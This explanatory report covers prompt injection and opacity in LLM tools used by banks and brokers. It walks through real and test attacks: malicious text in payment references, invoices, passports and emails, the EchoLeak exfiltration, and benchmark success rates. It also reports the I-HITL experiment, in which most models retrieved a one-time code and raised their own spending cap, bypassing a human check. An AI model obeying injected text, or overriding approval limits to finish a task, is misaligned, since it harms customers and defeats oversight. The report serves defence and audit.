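# Prompt injection and model opacity in the oversight of AI tools used in finance

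## What are LLM tools used for in finance, and what must a firm be able to show about them?

Prompt injection and opacity are two weaknesses of large language models (LLMs) that make them hard to audit and control. An LLM is a neural network, trained on text, that produces output one piece at a time from the text it receives. Banks, brokers and insurers use LLMs to read documents, answer customers, screen for financial crime and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an LLM processes so that the LLM departs from what its operator or user wanted. Opacity is the lack of a usable explanation for a model's output, whether the cause is the model's complexity, a vendor's secrecy or an unannounced change by the vendor.

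Prompt injection and model opacity are problems in other industries too, but in finance more people have the right to demand an explanation. When a bank sends money to the wrong account, getting it back may satisfy the customer, but risk staff, auditors and examiners will still want to know how the payment happened and whether it could happen again.

### An assistant that prepares payments

Suppose a brokerage firm's accounts department uses an LLM assistant to process supplier invoices. A cleaning contractor emails a PDF invoice for $18,400. The assistant picks out the contractor's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account number, compares them with the firm's records and prepares a payment, which a clerk then releases.

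At the centre of the assistant sits an LLM, and an LLM by itself only turns text into more text. It holds no record of this contractor or of what the firm agreed to pay. The surrounding software has to supply all that, and everything the model receives for one response is its context. For the cleaning invoice, the context would hold:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the firm or its vendor writes once and the software places at the start of every context (which details to extract, say, and a ban on preparing payments above $25,000);
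- the clerk's request to process the day's invoices;
- the text of the invoice;
- the contractor's entry in the supplier list and the pricing clause of its contract, both of which come from a retrieval system, a search engine over the firm's own documents that copies matching passages into the context;
- replies from other software, such as confirmation that a purchase order exists.

An agent is an LLM connected to software tools, so that its output can trigger actions such as sending a message or starting a payment. The model produces a line of text, in an agreed format, that names a tool and gives the details, such as which supplier to look up or what payment to create. Ordinary program code recognizes the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model produces its next output from the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. What the agent can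 do therefore depends on which tools the firm connects and what permissions those tools have.

The invoice is the clearest example in the list of untrusted text, meaning any text in the context that someone outside the firm could have written or altered. The contract clause may also qualify, if the contractor's lawyers drafted it. The model receives the whole context as one run of text and cannot reliably tell the firm's instructions from a supplier's, which makes prompt injection possible. An attack that arrives through the invoice rather than the clerk's own message is an indirect prompt injection.

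### What firms use LLMs for

Financial firms use LLMs mostly to process documents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and on their own account. It oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered persons, according to *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* by its president, Robert Cook. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists "Summarization and Information Extraction" as the top use of generative AI among FINRA members. (Generative AI produces text, images or code, and LLMs are its main form in office work.) The category covers condensing long texts and extracting names, relationships and other key facts from documents with no fixed layout, which is the first half of the invoice assistant's job. FINRA also observed that firms had started with internal processes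 and information retrieval, to save time.

A quarter of FINRA's member brokerages have told it they use generative AI, double the share a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), an account of the 2027 edition of FINRA's oversight report.

British figures look much higher. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth survey of the field, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, and that generative AI makes up 56% of the systems they reported. In the Bank of England's 2024 edition, foundation models, the class of general-purpose models that includes LLMs,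 made up 17% of use cases. The two categories do not match exactly, but the difference between them is too small to explain the increase. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that operations and IT account for about 31% of all systems, and that no other business area accounts for more than 11%.

ECB Banking Supervision, the arm of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's largest banks, reports that more than 85% of them use AI in some form. This is only weak evidence of how many use LLMs. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong rise between 2023 and 2024 in uses of AI that include credit scoring and fraud detection, both of which banks were doing with older statistical models long before LLMs existed.

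Each of these percentages describes the firms surveyed, not the whole financial industry. The UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares two of them. A government survey in early 2025 found AI in 21% of financial and real estate firms, while the Bank and the FCA had found it in about 75% of the firms they surveyed. Firm size probably explains much of the gap, since large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than double the rate of small ones. Use is also uneven among firms that have adopted AI. Wraight notes that almost half of the respondents to the 2026 UK survey reported ten or fewer AI systems, and that ten firms together ran 43% of the total. A typical examiner is therefore likely to meet either a firm with a few tools or a very large bank with many.

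### Tools that draft and tools that act

A drafting tool only produces text. If the invoice assistant shows the clerk a list of extracted details and the clerk types them into the payment system, the clerk can catch a mistake before the firm loses money. An acting tool changes something outside itself. It might create the payment, email the supplier or update the bank details on file. The same model can do either job. A firm turns a drafting tool into an acting tool by adding one connection, which takes little engineering but greatly changes what can go wrong.

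Drafting tools still need scrutiny. If a summary of a customer's letter leaves out the complaint, the person relying on the summary may never learn about it.

A middle option between typing everything by hand and letting the software pay is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. In this case, the assistant creates the payment and the clerk must approve it. How much protection this gives depends on what the clerk looks at. The clerk can check the payment by opening the PDF and comparing the account number with the supplier list. Reading only the assistant's summary shows just whether the summary matches the payment, and the assistant produced both.

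UK firms have given AI agents little authority to act on their own. Of the 196 firms in the Bank and FCA survey, 105 answered the detailed questions on agents, and 80% of those had deployed some, according to DIGIT. That figure includes agents that only support a person's decision, which are the most common kind. About 46% of the firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% were using agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

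Evidence from elsewhere is similar but thinner. The law firm Burges Salmon, citing a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% have gone beyond pilots. It thinks this second group is mainly young technology companies selling specialized products. *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news item from 凤凰网 that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026), FINRA's Greg Ruppert has seen agents at US brokers that talk to staff and clients, write and test software, work through fraud and money-laundering alerts, run business processes from end to end, and generate and execute trades under varying degrees of oversight. His list does not include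 the number of firms trying these uses.

### Who checks the tool

The business unit that owns the tool has first responsibility for it. For the invoice assistant, that is the accounts department, which decides what the assistant is for, watches its daily work and answers for its mistakes. Risk and compliance staff, whom the industry calls the second line, challenge the owner and can refuse approval, attach conditions or ask for more tests.

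Much of their work falls under model risk management, a firm's practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. Its central step is validation, in which people independent of a model's developers test whether it is fit for its purpose. To validate the invoice assistant, they might run several hundred old invoices through it, including poor scans, duplicates and invoices in foreign currencies, and compare the payments it prepares with those the firm should have made. They would also want to know what the assistant does with an invoice it cannot read.

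That work takes time, and some firms resent it. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers discussions the Bank of England held with other UK regulators in late 2025, describes firms' cautious second-line staff and traditional validation methods as slowing deployment. The complaint has some force, because the traditional methods were developed for models with a fixed set of numerical inputs, and an invoice can contain any text. But that range of possible inputs also gives second-line staff a reason to be cautious.

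The next check is internal audit, whose staff work for the firm but report to the board. They examine whether the owner and the second line did what the firm's policies required. For example, they might pick thirty payments and ask for the evidence behind each. Outside auditors, from an independent accounting firm, give an opinion on the firm's financial statements. They care about the assistant because its payments are recorded in the ledger.

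The last party is the supervisor, a public or self-regulatory body that oversees financial firms and sends examiners to inspect them. The word causes confusion in US brokerage, where firms also supervise their own staff. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each member firm to maintain a reasonably designed system, tailored to its business, for overseeing its staff and their activities. A branch manager who reviews a broker's emails is carrying out that duty for the firm, while a FINRA examiner who asks whether the manager reviewed them is acting for the supervisor. The firm still has the same duty if it buys an LLM tool to help with the emails.

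Nearly all firms have the inner layers on paper. In the UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI. DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews or tests for leaks of confidential data. ECB Banking Supervision described some European banks that were only starting to draw up inventories of their AI systems as they prepared for the EU's AI Act, and a validation team cannot test tools that nobody has listed.

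### What the firm must be able to show

Rulebooks differ, but someone who inspects an LLM tool will usually want the firm to show four things.

One thing a firm must be able to show is that the tool does what the firm approved it to do. The evidence is the validation report and the monitoring done since. Prompt injection directly undermines this evidence, because an assistant that handled several hundred ordinary invoices correctly may behave quite differently on one that contains injected instructions. Opacity also weakens the evidence when a vendor changes the model after approval and the firm keeps relying on tests of the old version.

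The firm must also be able to explain why the tool reached a given result, such as why it matched an invoice to a particular purchase order or flagged one customer and cleared another. Opacity affects this requirement most. FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain. Explaining results is harder still when the firm buys the tool from someone else. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents in the UK survey claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, while 24% claimed it of third-party systems.

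A firm must also be able to show who approved an action. A log can record the clerk's name and the time of the click, but prompt injection can make the name weaker evidence of informed approval. Text in the invoice may have shaped the summary the clerk relied on, and an agent under an attacker's influence may take steps that nobody approved.

Finally, the firm has to show what happened when the tool failed. For this it needs an audit trail, the stored record from which a third party can reconstruct what a system received, produced and did. For the cleaning invoice, the record would include the original PDF, the full context, the model version, every use of a tool and the clerk's decision. But after a prompt injection, the cause of the failure may be in a supplier's document that the firm did not think to keep. And because the model is opaque, an investigator with a complete record may still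 not know which sentence in the input caused the failure.

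## How does prompt injection work against a financial tool?

The invoice assistant cannot reliably distinguish the firm's instructions from a supplier's because its model processes both in the same way. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it in the context, adds that token to the end and predicts again. The firm's ban on payments above $25,000 and the contractor's description of the work are both in that context, so both affect the output. If a line in the PDF reads like an instruction about where to send the money, the model may act on it, because the prediction step doesn't check who wrote the line.

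To mark who wrote what, developers train chat models on conversations in which tags show the role of each passage, such as the user's message or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how models represent these roles internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probes could pick up only the effect of the tag. The researchers found that a passage's style produces much the same internal signal as its tag, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. Tags therefore help but do not provide a security boundary, because text from a web page that imitates the user's way of writing registers as the user's text and gains the user's authority.

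### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Many security staff first understand prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, a weakness websites have had for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a bank's website has a search box for payees, and the site's code pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL can then change the command and perhaps retrieve every customer's payees.

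Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately, as the placeholder's value. The command's function is already fixed by then, so the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Engineers can keep commands and values separate in a database because the engine handles them differently, but an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or highlighting which passages are data, adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

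David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider exploits for their own purposes. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C thinks they cannot fully fix an LLM. David C recommends that firms reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks by using ordinary program code to limit what the tool can do. If a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

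This judgement is about current LLMs, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever find a complete fix. Even so, it changes what an auditor can accept as evidence. An auditor can largely rule out SQL injection by reading a program's code and checking that it uses parameterised queries throughout. No similar inspection rules out prompt injection in an LLM tool, and a vendor who claims to have stopped it is claiming more than anyone has shown to be possible.

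### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the person using the tool types the instructions. For example, a customer might try to make a bank's chatbot reveal its system prompt. Early research on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They put instructions in material that an LLM application would later retrieve, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. When a user had Bing Chat open beside a web page, hidden text on the page could control the chatbot. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

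They also describe how the text can arrive. An attacker can leave it somewhere public where a search may find it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. A user can also introduce it unknowingly by copying a passage from the attacker's website into a chatbot.

An indirect attack involves a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user and an outside source that the agent consults. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, because the source has no right to direct the agent but its text influences the agent anyway. The attacker does not have to be present when this happens. After a direct attack, the bank knows which customer typed the message, but an indirect attack is harder to investigate because the activity appears under the name of a customer or employee who did nothing wrong.

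### Tests on two banking assistants

The online bank bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, offers an AI assistant inside its app. In April 2026 the security firm Blue41 published an account of a test on it. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack with four steps:

1. The attacker sent the customer €0.02 and placed instructions in the transfer's description field. The attacker had nothing more to do.
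2. The customer opened the app and asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions.
3. The assistant fetched the transaction records, including the new transfer, and the software placed them in the model's context.
4. The model acted on the text in the description field. The assistant showed the customer a false request to reauthenticate, presented as coming from the bank.

The last step is phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted organization to obtain passwords or other details. Customers have learned to distrust emails that ask for their login, but this request appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email. People have even more reason to trust their bank's app. The attack also did not require the assistant to be able to move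 money, so a firm cannot assume that an assistant limited to reading records is harmless.

bunq already had filters against prompt injection. Such a filter examines a piece of text and estimates whether it contains an attack. It can catch a crude attempt with high confidence, but the text in the successful test avoided the usual phrases and resembled ordinary transaction data. On its own it gave little sign of malicious intent. The harm arose only when the assistant retrieved the text, combined it with the rest of the context and wrote a reply, and a filter that looks at the description field alone cannot detect that.

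Blue41 and bunq discussed giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting the links it could display and monitoring its replies for anomalies. Vissers and Van hamme report that the two firms tested the fix together and found that it worked, but they do not specify which remedies bunq adopted.

This was a controlled demonstration, and the account comes from Blue41, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents. It includes no count of failed attempts, so it shows that the attack was possible but gives little indication of how reliably it worked. Blue41 has also published a nearly identical account that refers only to "a leading European bank", so the two should count as one test.

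Another security firm, Positive Security, found a related flaw at a different bank. Its report, *Banking AI XSS* (2026), describes tests on the assistant of the firm's own business bank, which it does not name. The bank's website displayed the assistant's replies without removing web code from them. The testers uploaded an invoice PDF with white text on a white background. The assistant repeated code from that text in its reply, and the browser ran the code inside the customer's logged-in session. An attacker could have used this to send requests to the bank as the customer, and only the bank's additional login checks could then have stopped the attacker from emptying the account.

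Positive Security also delivered code through the reference fields of two one-cent transfers. The evidence for this route is weaker because in the recorded demonstration the testers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own message to the assistant. They did this partly to avoid sending many suspicious transfers through a live banking system.

The bank first classified the flaw as one that customers could use only against themselves. That would have been right for a direct injection, but here a supplier or a stranger could provide the text. The bank accepted the finding after Positive Security explained this. It had the flaw fixed two days after the original report, by making the website show any code in a reply as plain text. The change protects the customer's session, but it would not by itself prevent an attack like the one on bunq, which needed only a reply containing a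 false message in ordinary words.

### EchoLeak, an attack through office software

A financial firm can be exposed to prompt injection without building a banking assistant. Banks, brokers and insurers, like other businesses, use Microsoft's office software. Its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can read the emails and files that its user can. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract confidential data through Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim published the details in June.

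Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through. The employee later asked Copilot about internal matters. Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material, and the model wrote a reply containing an image link with confidential data in its address. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker. Copilot's settings allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but the request went through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list.

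The employee did not have to click on anything. Copilot's answer did not mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production LLM system. "Real-world" refers to the product, since Microsoft reported no known attack on its customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

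### Where outsiders' text enters financial tools

Many of the documents that financial firms process with LLMs come from outside the firm. The main entry points are these:

| Text | Who can write it | What the tool might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment references | Anyone who sends the customer money | Answering questions about an account |
| Invoices | Suppliers, or criminals who pose as them | Preparing payments |
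| Identity documents | People who apply for an account | Checking who a customer is |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Drafting replies, finding information |
| News feeds and web pages | Publishers, site owners, people who post comments | Researching companies, trading |
| Company filings and research reports | Companies, analysts and the agencies that format their documents | Summarizing for staff |

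Several of these inputs feed tools that customers never see. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems are vulnerable as well as public chatbots. It adds that attackers may choose images or unusual file types in the hope that the software that processes them has weaker defences.

Financial firms must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, demonstrated a prompt injection attack on an AI agent that processes passports for this purpose. According to Biometric Update, the passport contained tiny hidden text. Text-recognition software read it correctly, the agent treated it as an instruction, and the system ran a database query and sent the results to an outside address. The agent could read and write other customers' data. Park's team built the system for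 the demonstration, so the result is evidence about a type of design, not about any particular bank. A firm that tests each component separately could still miss this problem, because the text recognition worked as intended.

Text from a reputable source can also contain hidden instructions, so checking the publisher is not enough. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits*, Turrin describes finding them in a research report about bank deposits issued as digital tokens. The report's publisher, RWA.io, was as surprised as Turrin, who points to the outside agencies that format such reports.

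Hidden instructions exist on the public web but are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. With two further sources, they counted more than 15,000 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Many came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect AI visitors, and around 1,500 were attempts to manipulate a reputation. But the researchers searched using a list of nearly 4,000 known phrases, so they would probably have missed text as carefully disguised as the description field in the bunq test.

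The OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler documented two active campaigns in which websites used hidden instructions to make AI agents send payments. The entry mentions financial losses but gives no amount, and its summary was written by an AI system, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is.

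*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests trading agents that receive prices, technical indicators and the news as free text. Most of its attacks contain no instructions and give the agent false or slanted information, such as an invented event at a company. These attacks are not prompt injection, and even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop them, because the agent is supposed to take the news into account. A firm that tests a trading tool only for injected instructions will miss this weakness.

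### Why the access records can look normal

FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals* explains that injected text manipulates a tool into misusing its legitimate access to the firm's data and systems. The attacker does not need to break into a computer or gain any unauthorized access. Much of a firm's security monitoring is therefore a poor fit for prompt injection, because it looks for signs of unauthorized access. It might flag repeated failed logins, an unfamiliar device or an employee who opens files unrelated to their job.

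In the bunq test, an access log could have accurately shown a customer logging in and the assistant fetching that customer's own transactions, as requested. With the invoice assistant, if injected text replaced the contractor's account number, the payment system would receive a properly formatted request from an authorized tool, then an approval from an authorized clerk.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of LLM agents in commerce and finance, looked for such paths systematically. They divided an agent system into layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of funds and the settlement of payments, and asked for each pair whether a compromise in one layer could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's defences. They identified 12 kinds of attack, some of which they consider speculative. An injected prompt can lead to an unauthorized transfer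 because a payment system checks whether the agent has permission but cannot check why the agent made the request. More generally, *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), notes that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels.

A delay can also hide the connection between a malicious email and a data leak. The email may sit in a mailbox for weeks before an employee's question causes the assistant to retrieve it. An investigator who looks only at the minutes before the leak would find an employee asking an ordinary question. To find the cause, the investigator needs the text that the model received, which access logs do not usually include.

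Some of the evidence may lie outside the firm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a test on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions caused the tool to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The tool sent them from the provider's servers, so the transfer might not appear in the user's browser or in the firm's monitoring of its own devices. Small brokerages are especially likely to face this problem because, as FINRA notes, they typically use AI tools from vendors who manage the security controls.

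## How often do injection attacks succeed against current models?

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the system do what the attacker wanted. In a large September 2026 test of payment agents, the rate was about 0.2%. In a January 2026 test of financial agents, it ranged from 6.7% to 50%, depending on the model. Newer models may explain part of the gap, but the tests also differed in the agents' tasks, the attackers' methods and what counted as a success.

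### What a test must fix before the number means anything

How well a model resists injection attacks can depend on the job it is doing. The website SuperAlign quotes Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with the extra safeguards switched off. No attack succeeded against an agent that wrote code with a restricted set of tools, even with 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. If a vendor tells the brokerage firm that 2% of attacks on its invoice assistant succeed, the firm should first ask what the assistant was doing in the test.

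By 200 attempts, the attack success rate against the computer-operating agent had risen to 78.6%. A bank that expects persistent criminals needs this figure, but a vendor could truthfully report only the lower rate from fewer attempts.

The attacker's knowledge matters too. Someone who knows which model the firm uses, what its system prompt contains and which clerk handles the invoices can tailor a PDF to all three. Most outsiders know much less. The firm should also find out whether the attackers in a test adapted, studying each failure and rewriting the text to get past the defence. Many tests instead replay a fixed list of attacks, which makes models easy to compare, but the list becomes outdated as developers train new models to resist those attacks.

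Finally, the test needs a sensible definition of success. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. People had written the attacks for a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, in which they tried to talk a payment agent into breaking its rules. Under one set of rules, the models requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, but those rules allowed documented payments to one approved recipient, so a request did not necessarily break them. Uchibeke therefore also counted payments to recipients that the rules did not permit, and found 140 in 76,842 runs (0.18%) across the three sets of rules that allowed only certain recipients.

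### Financial tests on models from 2024 and 2025

AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that researchers released in 2024, is still a common starting point. One of its four parts simulates a bank, with 11 tools for the agent, 16 ordinary tasks such as making a payment or summarizing a statement, and nine attacker goals. Researchers pair tasks with goals and place the attacker's text in data that the agent reads during the task. They record whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it still finished the customer's task.

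*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used the 16 banking tasks to test attacks that try to make the agent email the customer's personal details to an outside address. The attacks succeeded around 20% of the time against most of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 4 had the highest attack success rate, at 40%. On a larger set of 48 tasks, the average rate was around 15%. Under attack, most models' completion rate for the customer's tasks also fell by between 15 and 50 percentage points.

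The averages cover wide variation depending on what the attack asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked some data in 93% of cases when the attack did not ask for a password, but none when it asked only for a password. The models had evidently learned to protect passwords more than account balances or home addresses, but a bank needs to protect all three. Each of these percentages is based on only 16 tasks, so one more leak would raise it by about six points. Alizadeh and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had inside knowledge of how the agent retrieves its data, which makes an attack more likely to succeed.

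All six models and those in the next test are now old, although a firm that bought its tool in 2025 may still be running one of them. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated workplaces based on real regulatory cases, covering lending, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management. Each has permission checks, a log and a database that the agent can change. An attack counts as successful when the system's state shows a violation, such as an approval that the rules forbid. The system's state is stronger evidence than an agent's claim to have approved something, because models sometimes describe actions they have not taken.

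The researchers defined 107 weaknesses and attacked each with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. These succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max, 37.6% against GPT-4o, 7.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded twice as often in insurance as in compliance and anti-money-laundering work.

Yang and colleagues class only 214 of the 856 attacks as prompt injection, so these figures are not simply injection rates. Half of the attacks are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, and the rest rely on false authority or emotional pressure. For the weaker models, counting only injection attacks changes the success rate little. The two injection techniques succeeded against Qwen3-Max 51% of the time on average, almost the same as the average for all eight techniques.

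In customer service, the attacker is often the customer. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 scripts, across ten kinds of service, in which customers try to obtain refunds or other concessions they are not entitled to. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 was the most vulnerable of the five models tested. The agents had no tools, and Zhang scored only their first reply, so the study measures what an agent would promise rather than what a company would pay out.

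GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the five models under test, also graded the replies. Grading by LLMs can be unreliable. Uchibeke had two other LLMs read the transcripts of the payment test and compared their verdicts with the record of actual payments. One caught 99.1% of the confirmed successes, but the other caught only 64.4%.

### Nine of ten models, but no attacker

At the start of November 2026, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that nine out of ten frontier models had bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps. Despite the headline, nobody tricked the agents in the experiment that produced this figure.

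Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale (*I-HITL*, 2026) gave each model an email inbox, a web tool and a cryptocurrency wallet from the company Circle. The wallet had a daily spending cap of 0.01 USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar), or about one cent. Raising the cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner, and the model could read the owner's inbox.

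The researchers asked each agent to pay three one-cent invoices, which was more than the cap allowed in a day. They ran the task 20 times per model. Nine of the ten models fetched the code from the inbox and raised their own limit in at least one run. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, paid what the cap allowed and told the user about the remaining invoices.

The models removed a human check to finish a job the user had given them. This isn't prompt injection, because no outsider's text redirected the agent. For an auditor, the finding may be more worrying than an attack, since a firm could block every malicious document and still have an agent that approves its own requests.

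Two further experiments did involve attackers. In one, the agent had the same invoices to pay, but an outsider's email encouraged it to raise the cap. Seven models did so, down from nine in the earlier experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often than before because they identified the email as a likely attack and left the decision to the user.

The other experiment tested indirect prompt injection. The user asked only for a summary of the inbox, which contained a series of emails from an attacker posing as the user. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did this frequently and Gemini 2.5 Flash did it once in 20 runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. The agents had standing instructions to treat emails as data and never as commands, but this was evidently not enough for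 the weaker models.

"Nine of ten" and "five of ten" are also counts of models, not attack success rates. A model that failed once in 20 runs counts the same as one that failed every time. Twenty clean runs don't prove that a model is safe, either. A model that raised the cap in 14% of all runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not doing so in 20 runs. Claude Opus 5.5's result is encouraging, but a bank that planned to run such an agent thousands of times a day would need a much longer test.

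### Results for the models of autumn 2026

Uchibeke's 0.18% is the best available figure for payment agents built on recent models. It pools results from all 14 models and from two ways of replaying each attack, one using only the attacker's final message and the other using the whole conversation. The attackers wrote directly to the agent, so the figure covers only direct injections.

The true rate against a determined attacker is probably higher. Nearly 98% of the attacks date from one week in March 2026, and replaying them gives attackers no chance to study a newer model and adjust. Uchibeke's company sells a check on agents' payments and has a commercial interest in showing that models fail without one, so the low figure is unlikely to reflect a bias in the models' favour.

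Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. The card's summary also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. The comparison with Claude Opus 5 helps someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't give a bank an attack success rate to use in a risk assessment.

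In its June card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection test run by the outside firm Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's reading of the card, puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on coding tasks at 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts at each scenario, so it matters whether the 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of single attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, attacks succeeded in almost none of them, but if it is a share of attempts, a persistent attacker might still succeed in many scenarios.

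Firms cannot always get such figures. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures early in 2026 and found that only Anthropic published how attack success rates changed between one attempt and 200. A low attack success rate on coding tasks is also only indirect evidence about an assistant that reads invoices, as the results for the two Opus 4.6 agents showed.

### What repetition does to a small rate

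Suppose that a malicious invoice has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant. The assistant then resists each one with probability 0.99. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, it resists all of 100 such invoices with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

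1 − (1 − p)^k

A low attack success rate is little reassurance when an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000.

Real tries are not independent, however, and the formula usually predicts more successes than occur in published tests. The table applies the formula to three systems for which testers measured both the success rate of a single try and the result of repeated tries. For FinVault, the eight tries are the eight techniques against the same weakness.

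| System | Success rate per try | Tries | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max in FinVault | 50.0% | 8 | 99.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in FinVault | 6.7% | 8 | 42.6% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If the assistant at one firm in 100 always obeys a certain attack and the assistants at the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, as before. But an attacker who picks a firm at random and sends it the same attack 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, because every try at that firm ends the same way. More generally, whenever p varies between targets but stays fixed at each one, putting the average p into the formula gives too high an answer.

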